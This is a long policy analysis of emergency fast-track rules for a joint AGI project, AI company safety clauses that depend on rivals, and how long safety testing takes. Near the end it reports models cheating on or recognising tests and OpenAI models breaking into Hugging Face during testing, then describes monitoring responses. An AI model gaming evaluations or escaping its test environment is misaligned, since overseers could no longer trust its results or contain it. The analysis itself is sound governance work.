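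Training compute is the most precise of these triggers, and the Intelsat draft already sets a threshold of 10^27 operations for members' own models. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and might average 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days and draw roughly 450 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. If the rival spread the run over a year, it would need only about 80,000 chips.

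The threshold would also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 10^26 in two years. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Washington, took only about 4 × 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is 1/250 of the Intelsat threshold.

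A breakout would make this problem much worse, because automated AI research is meant to find better algorithms quickly. Forethought considers a future in which leaders take seriously a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year. With that gain, a capability that had needed 10^27 operations would need 10^22, the level at which monitoring of training would only begin under the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

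The project could lower its threshold as algorithms improve, but under Forethought's draft the United States could probably do this alone. If the same threshold triggered the suspension of vetoes, the United States could declare an emergency by lowering it.

Chips and power are easier for outsiders to observe. The draft agreement on superintelligence would locate chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Its coalition would include both the United States and China, whereas a joint project that left out the rival's home state would have no inspections or mandatory reporting there. Even an accurate count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for, and a laboratory could switch a data centre from serving customers to training without any visible change.

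Better algorithms make compute thresholds misleading but not benchmarks, which measure capability directly. However, benchmarks mostly cover released models, and even AI companies have trouble judging their rivals' unreleased ones.

Signs of automated research are the closest to the actual danger and the hardest to see. Outsiders might notice that a laboratory has stopped hiring researchers, releases better models at shorter intervals, or keeps more of its computing power for internal use. These signs also have innocent explanations, such as a shortage of money or a new product.

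### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of a breakout in a given quarter is 5%, and a warning sign goes off in 80% of quarters with a breakout and 10% of quarters without one. Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 would have a breakout, and the sign would go off in 40 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be real.

A second sign helps greatly if it is independent. With the same error rates, both signs would go off in 32 of the 50 real breakouts and in about 10 of the 950 other quarters, so a breakout would be about 77% likely given both. In the earlier example with v = 0.5, speeding up made sense only above about 57%, so it would be justified after two independent alarms but not after one.

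If both reports come from one origin, such as the same spy, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 30%. Members often won't know whether two reports are independent:

| Evidence | Chance of a breakout |
| --- | --- |
| No information | 5% |
| One alarm | 30% |
| One alarm, while an independent sign stays quiet | 9% |
| Two alarms from one origin | 30% |
| Two alarms, with an even chance that the second just copies the first | 41% |
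| Two independent alarms | 77% |

Signs from different sources can still have the same cause. A large new data centre would raise estimates of a laboratory's chips and power use, even if the laboratory built it to serve customers. A project that wants independent evidence should therefore pair a sign about hardware with one about capability or research.

Requiring two alarms would make the project miss 36% of real breakouts instead of 20%. A better rule might be to require any two out of three independent signs. Under the same assumptions, this rule would catch about 90% of breakouts, and a breakout would be about 63% likely when the rule was met. However, three independent signs would be hard to find, and nobody has enough experience of breakouts to know the real error rates.

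### If-then commitments

AI companies already apply fixed thresholds to themselves. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. One example of X is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Such promises let people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds.

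The same argument could persuade the members of a joint project to accept a fast-track clause. A member that thinks a breakout is very unlikely gives up little by agreeing to a trigger it expects never to go off.

In practice, it has been hard to establish whether a fixed trigger has been met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them, though it had not determined that it had. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave the ambiguity of its capability levels as one reason. It had these difficulties even with full access to its own models, and a joint project would not have that access to a rival's.

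Anthropic could respond to the doubt by adding the safeguards anyway, with modest drawbacks. But a fast-track authority removes safeguards when the threshold is met, so if the members acted on the possibility of a breakout, they would often skip a review unnecessarily. Fixed triggers are therefore much better suited to precautions such as tighter security than to a shorter safety review.

Compute thresholds have drawn similar criticism. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, but don't think compute alone should decide which safeguards a model needs.

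### Mixed designs

Heim and Koessler's idea fits a trigger that only opens a vote. If any one of the three signs appeared, the members would have to meet within, say, 48 hours and see the evidence. No member could delay the discussion, and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting. In the example, this trigger would catch about 99% of breakouts. With quarterly checks, the project would meet a little more than once a year, and about five in six of those meetings would be unnecessary. Members might eventually stop taking the meetings seriously because most would be false alarms.

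A declaration could also require a minimum of evidence. Members would still decide by judgement, but could not vote to suspend vetoes until two independent warning signs had appeared. The European Stability Mechanism has a similar rule, under which two outside bodies must certify an emergency before an 85% vote. Requiring two signs would guard best against an invented threat if at least one came from a source that the reporting member didn't control. Otherwise a government with good satellites and good spies could supply both itself.

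These two designs work well together when one sign is enough to call a meeting and a vote requires two. In the three-month warning scenario, the report would bring the members together at once, but they could not shorten the review until other evidence supported the report. On the IEA's timetable, the whole process would take eight days, less than a tenth of the warning period.

The IEA's own design, in which measures start automatically unless a large majority stops them, seems too strong for a shorter review. With nine founders, seven would have to vote to stop the suspension, so three could keep it going because of one false alarm. The design might suit steps that the project can easily undo, such as moving computing power from customers to safety work. The IEA's rule for ending measures is also useful. The secretariat repeats the trigger calculation every month, and if it finds that the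 shortage has eased, the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them.

Requiring a minimum of evidence would still fail if a rival broke out in a way that none of the listed signs covered. The IEA treaty allows any appropriate measure in an unforeseen emergency, but only by unanimity. In the joint AGI project, that would let either objector block a response to a real threat. In such cases, the members could instead use their ordinary rules for major decisions, which two founders usually can't block.

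## AI company clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several AI companies have safety policies that promise certain precautions and describe how the behaviour of a rival close to a dangerous capability could change those promises. These clauses are the closest existing equivalent to a fast-track authority, although each binds only one company. There are no other members to veto the company's decision, so the people who would gain from moving faster also judge whether the rival's behaviour justifies it.

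### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote made an exception for an "extreme emergency". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), quotes Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor is building AI so recklessly that it will probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless somebody stops it, and AI is useful for stopping it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

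Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

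Anthropic's 2024 exception no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult governments. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules to help stop a dangerous rival, while the 2024 version allowed it to do so because the rival had made Anthropic's own caution less useful. A joint AGI project could change in the same way, from suspending vetoes to stop a danger to suspending them because the danger would exist whatever the project did.

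### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with two lists. One contains plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

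Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own plans when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such AI make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by major states nor the developer's own staff with the most access could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stricter standard alone, so it no longer needs an exception for when a rival is reckless.

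The remaining commitments about competitors work in the opposite direction, by requiring more caution in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists three of them in an appendix:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
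- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

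A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

This reverses the burden of proof. Before 2026, the safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was reckless. Now Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has good evidence that rivals are far behind or careful. Suppose one warning sign has put the chance of a rival's breakout at 30%, as in the earlier example. Under the old clause, the safeguards would have stayed, because a 30% chance hardly shows that a rival is about to pass a threshold. Under the new one, a 30% chance seems too high for "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Anthropic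 concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

The appendix sets only a minimum, though. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and by July the policy included a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

Version 3.0 also added a check that a joint project could copy. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, and goes ahead mainly because its own models add little to that risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must also describe how its capabilities and precautions compare with its competitors', and how the comparison affected its decision.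 More people therefore have to agree when the company relies on an argument about rivals, whereas a fast-track authority usually reduces that number. Since late April the trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was probably still current in mid-November 2026, when the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

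### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The version of April 2025 did, and it was still the latest when GovAI's brief came out that October. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It also had to meet four conditions:

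1. The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI would publicly acknowledge the change.
3. Its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.
4. It would share information to support that claim.

The third condition limits a race to the bottom. If every company had it, none could be the first to let its standards fall below the others', so only a company without the condition could start lowering standards. The others could then lower their own, as long as they stayed slightly above that company's.

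Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had no such clause. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, which lets it adjust a model's security level if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also describes its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

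In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged the opposite response to a rival nearing AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it may find it hard to call a longtime competitor value-aligned. Still, the pledge makes OpenAI's response depend on how careful the rival is, which the proposals for a joint project mostly leave out.

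The clauses would give very different answers if each company received the three-month warning about an outside laboratory:

| Clause | Does the warning meet it? | What the company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Only if the laboratory is a clearly bad actor and catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Probably, if the report is reliable and the laboratory's safeguards are weaker | Lower its safeguards |
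| Anthropic, 2026 | It needs no such condition | Go ahead, with no duty to delay if the laboratory is careless |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not until the laboratory has the system | Keep its safeguards for now |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Yes, if the laboratory is careful and shares OpenAI's values | Stop competing and help |

OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the strongest evidence, but a company that followed it could not use it to get ahead of the rival. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed an earlier response, based on a forecast that might be wrong.

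### How the clauses widened

Anthropic widened an exception in its policy because it expected a reckless rival, before any emergency had occurred. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while less careful ones move ahead. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and version 3.4 contains the same words.

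The sequence can't show that emergency clauses always widen, because it covers only one company and Google DeepMind narrowed its wording within a year. Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite, including the difficulty of telling when a model had reached one of the company's capability levels. A policy's wording is also weak evidence of how a company behaves.

A joint project's clause would also be harder to change than Anthropic's. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and the company issued nine versions in less than three years. In Forethought's draft, an amendment is a major decision. Members who wanted a wider exception would probably find it easier to reinterpret existing words, such as "imminent", than to amend the clause. The treaty could define those words. It could also require unanimity to remove the two conditions that Anthropic dropped in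 2024, which were an outside consultation and a reason to think that the exception would help to stop the danger.

### Comparing risk with competitors

All these exceptions rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. A common baseline is a world without the model, or the models available in an earlier year, but here it is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared risk with competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though the last three are weaker examples. Amazon, for instance, asks whether a model helps people more than existing tools such as internet search, and those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

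Williams and colleagues divide the judgement into three steps, and think each is very difficult:

1. The company has to work out whether the other model has passed a dangerous threshold. Companies struggle to do this even with their own models, and a competitor's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated.
2. It has to work out whether the other model lacks equivalent safeguards. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as changes made before release, may not be visible from the model's behaviour.
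3. It has to show that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

The third step fails more often than it might seem. For a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, a second unprotected model adds nothing only if the terrorist already knows about the first one, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people who use unsafe models, so another unsafe product adds to it directly.

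The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, two such models have almost a 2% chance between them, and they might also help each other. The joint project faces the same problem, because the earlier formula counted only the first system to arrive, but both systems might end up in use. If the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the two risks are independent, adding a fully reviewed project system with a 5% risk brings the total to 24%. Adding a rushed one with a 20% risk brings it to 36%, so the project's own review is still useful even if the rival is careless.

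Marginal risk can still be a reasonable measure. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But Williams and colleagues point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that one careless company could set the standard for everybody, and that many small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. A company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it might also find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

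### The collective-action defence

Anthropic defends its position as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so if the careful ones pause while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace. The careful ones also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry. On this view, a developer's promise to pause even if others don't could make the world less safe. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

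In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote about if-then commitments in the context of a "high-stakes, global technology race". Such commitments can require delays, which are a bigger disadvantage when others don't have to wait. Williams and colleagues use Karnofsky's phrase to explain why companies might want to measure themselves against competitors, although no company gives this reason in its framework.

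Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes its aim as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers.

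Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and pushing others to race too. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify that effect, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. This is a serious objection to the collective-action defence, which treats rivals' speed as fixed. If rivals hurry partly because of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic adds more risk than a comparison of its models with theirs suggests.

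### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". In a document dated a day earlier and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, though not with certainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner thinks both can be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about the company's overall direction.

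METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that the company's private data implied its overall progress, whatever the cause, had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The threshold requires a doubling, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. Most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

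It is unclear whether the appendix on competitors now applies, and Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it filed. Either way, the duties to delay probably don't bind Anthropic. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead is unlikely. Strong evidence that every close competitor is careful would be just as hard to get.

On 30 November Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*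 (2026) reports that the company had also held back some releases until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model. Six weeks is half of the warning period in the story, and a large part of a lead of a few months.

The delay is good evidence that a company can hold back while rivals are close, even when its policy doesn't appear to require it. But Anthropic chose the delay and can end it, and the policy wouldn't force it to delay again. Amodei now wants Congress to let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted, which would take that decision away from the companies.

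## Whether safety review should be exempt from suspension

Governments that build AGI together could bind themselves more tightly than Anthropic has, by agreeing that a fast-track authority may suspend member vetoes but not the safety veto. There are three main positions on this:

- No emergency can suspend the review. If the review board withholds approval, the project waits, whatever the rival does.
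- The project can shorten the review but not skip it. The board still has to approve each step, but sooner and perhaps on less evidence.
- The project can suspend the review if a higher body, such as the members' heads of government, openly accepts the risk.

In the three-month warning scenario, the project would finish three months after the rival laboratory if safety review could never be suspended. If the review were cut in half, the two would finish at about the same time. With a waiver, the project could deploy as soon as the governments signed it.

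### The argument for an exemption

A rival's progress does not make the project's own system any safer. If the board thought the system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a warning about the rival gives it no reason to change that estimate. In the earlier expected-loss formula, a warning changes the project's chance of being first but not its accident risk. This premise is hard to deny, but the members could accept the 20% figure and still decide that the risk is now worth taking.

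A system that nobody can control would harm every member, including the one that asked to move faster, and people outside the project, who have no vote. A government can reasonably give up its own veto, but it is much less clear that nine governments can give up a protection for everyone else. However, a rival's uncontrolled system would harm the same people, so this is a reason to worry about both systems.

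People also tend to judge risks badly under pressure. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told a colleague to think like a manager rather than an engineer. They reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Earlier flights had damaged the seals without disaster, which had made the risk look acceptable.

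A rival's breakout would put far more pressure on reviewers than a launch schedule does. But one famous failure is not enough evidence that hurried decisions are usually worse. Fear can also make a board too cautious, since people would probably blame the board less for a disaster the rival caused than for one that resulted from its own approval.

### The risk of waiting

The reply to this argument is that delay has risks of its own. Suppose the project's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 40% chance. A board that can't approve anything above 5% would block the project's system. If that system could have stopped the rival's from doing harm, the world would be left with the larger risk. By following its rules, the board would have made the most important strategic decision of the crisis, which no government gave it the authority to make.

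An absolute rule might also delay the project by far more than three months. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts pauses for a national project, but they are harder to accept when a rival that does no review is about to finish.

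But the reply assumes that the project's system would prevent harm from the rival's, and a second system would by itself add to the danger. The members would need to say exactly how their system would prevent harm, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before the rival's system could exploit them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects to need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, but says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026).

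A specific defensive use might not need a waiver. A safety case covers a system in a particular setting, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve a model for some internal purposes and not others. It should take less time to show that a model can safely look for flaws in power-grid software on computers cut off from the internet than to show that it is safe to release.

### A board limited to technical safety

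Hastings-Woodhouse tries to keep the board out of strategy by limiting it to safety decisions. The board would decide whether it is safe to train a model above a new compute threshold, and whether it is safe to use the model for particular kinds of research. It could halt the project but would have no say in whether or how to negotiate with adversaries afterwards.

According to a footnote in the proposal, there is no "bright line" between safety and strategy. For example, fear of falling behind could change how much risk the board tolerates, even if nobody intends it to. The line is also unclear for a model that makes forecasts for the government. The board could test how often the model makes up misleading predictions, but it would be less able to judge whether a forecast might be self-fulfilling, or how adversaries would react to the government having such a model.

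The case for exempting safety review seems weakest where the board also sets the acceptable level of risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Estimating that a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is a technical task, though a difficult one. Deciding that 10% is too high depends on what would happen otherwise, including what the rival would do. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 US National Research Council report that distinguishes between these two tasks for hazardous chemicals. The report didn't recommend separate staff for each, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still have a separate team that only estimates risk.

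A joint project's member governments could set the risk limit when they sign the treaty. In a breakout they could vote to raise it from 5% to 10%, but they could not ask the reviewers to change their estimate. This is probably the best version of the third position, because everyone could see how much risk each government had accepted. But there are no established methods for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so reviewers under pressure could easily let their estimate slip from 12% to 9%, below the raised limit.

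The board also needs the power to refuse. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose vetoes over military uses of AI research. They warn that when reviewers can only advise, organisations may do the paperwork instead of changing their decisions. They would tie vetoes to thresholds set in advance and allow appeals. In a joint project, an appeal to a second panel of experts might correct an overcautious board without leaving the decision to politicians.

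### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Human rights law already exempts some rights from suspension in an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1966, lets a state suspend other rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency, go no further than the situation strictly requires, and tell the treaty's other parties which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion.

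The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in 2001 that some rights are exempt from suspension because suspending them could never be necessary. Jailing people because they can't fulfil a contract, for example, does nothing to end a war. That reason doesn't apply well to safety review, because skipping it does save time.

Safety review more closely resembles a prisoner's right to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. Article 4 doesn't list this right, but the committee held that states must preserve it even in an emergency because it protects the rights that are listed. Safety review similarly protects people from an uncontrolled system. In a crisis, a court can hear a case quickly but must still hear it, which supports shortening a safety review rather than skipping it. However, the covenant has not stopped governments from torturing prisoners, so a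 ban on suspending safety review would also need outsiders who could check that the review took place.

### Vaccines and reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medicine in an emergency before full approval. The health secretary first declares that the circumstances justify it. The FDA must then find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Scientists therefore still judge each product after a politician declares the emergency, but against a lower standard that Congress wrote in advance.

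This procedure had mixed results during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, after President Trump had praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the FDA authorized it for some hospital patients. It withdrew the authorization in June because the drug was unlikely to work. The agency was firmer about vaccines. In October it asked manufacturers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose, despite resistance from the White House. It authorized the first vaccine on 11 December.

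Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme, saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another. Moderna began its final trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, while an earlier-phase trial was still running. Manufacturers also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, so a failure would have wasted money but not put patients at risk. The programme kept its safety checks, and AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for about six weeks after a volunteer in Britain fell ill.

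An AGI project could similarly build its tests and secure computers while a model was still in training, and start reviewing unfinished versions. Some of that work would be wasted if the model changed. The comparison has limits, because a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and may be harder to withdraw than a vaccine if problems appear later.

American reactor rules allow operators to depart from a licence condition in an emergency, but only when they need to act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the step first, and the plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. The rule would not allow an operator to run a reactor harder because another company was building a dangerous one.

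A joint project might want a similar exception for using a partly reviewed model to stop an attack in progress. But when a rival laboratory is three months from a dangerous capability, the members have time to look for a response that keeps the safety review.

### The Trinity check

The Manhattan Project checked for a possible catastrophe while its scientists feared that Germany was ahead. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. In a 1959 interview, Compton recalled that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above about three in a million. Bethe later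 insisted that the danger had never been real.

The first nuclear bomb was tested at Trinity in July 1945, but the best-known paper on whether such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, is dated August 1946. It found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, but still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

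So fear of a rival didn't stop the scientists from checking, though Hastings-Woodhouse says it led them to accept risks, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The scientists were also checking their own work, and bomb designers sometimes made serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, mainly because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

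A few physicists could work out on paper whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a similar calculation to show whether an AI system will stay under control, so a project has to rely much more on tests, which take time.

### How long AI safety testing takes

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its o3 model in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Sources said the company wanted to keep up with its competitors. Testers had found concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025), which summarizes the same report. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

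Some testers of o3 had longer. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published testing periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Examples include:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
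| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies don't publish testing periods, so the ones listed may not be typical. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

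The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside testers with only one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time and access would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, so a thorough review can also help a safe model win approval.

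Developers also need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks companies to state how long their safety teams had to interpret test results before release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 some testers were still getting days instead of weeks to test models. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model with strict usage limits, and models were increasingly cheating on tests or learning to recognize them. Companies grant this access voluntarily and can stop. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company.

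This is good evidence that short tests find less, but not that they have caused a catastrophe. A joint project could also do better than these companies, because it would own the model and could give its reviewers full access. Charnock and colleagues explain that reviewers with full access can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, which can reveal dangers that questioning it would miss. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks.

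### What a half-length review could miss

Suppose the project's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without review, and a six-month review cuts that to 5%. If each month of review removes the same share of the remaining risk, a three-month review would leave 10%. But if nothing worrying turns up in the first two months, as reportedly happened with GPT-4, and the reduction is spread the same way over the last four, a three-month review would leave about 14%.

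The table applies these numbers to the earlier example of an even race, with v = 0.3. It assumes that halving the review gives the project half the advantage that skipping it would.

| Review | Accident risk | Chance of being first | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| Three months, steady progress | 10% | 65% | 0.219 |
| Three months, nothing found in the first two | 14% | 65% | 0.246 |
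| None | 20% | 80% | 0.248 |

A shorter review is the best choice if reviewers make steady progress, but no better than a full one if dangers show up late in the review. The project could record when reviewers found serious flaws in its earlier models and use those records to set a minimum review length before any crisis. A three-month review would still be about three times as long as the European code's 20 business days, though a system that can automate AI research would probably need more testing than current models.

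### Two pauses at OpenAI

A review also creates risks while it is under way. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. If so, the project would need to protect the reviews before training and internal use as well as the one before release, and secure the computers on which it runs its tests.

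OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its Astra model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

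OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and to monitor more of its training. It estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the security work was very costly and delayed its research.

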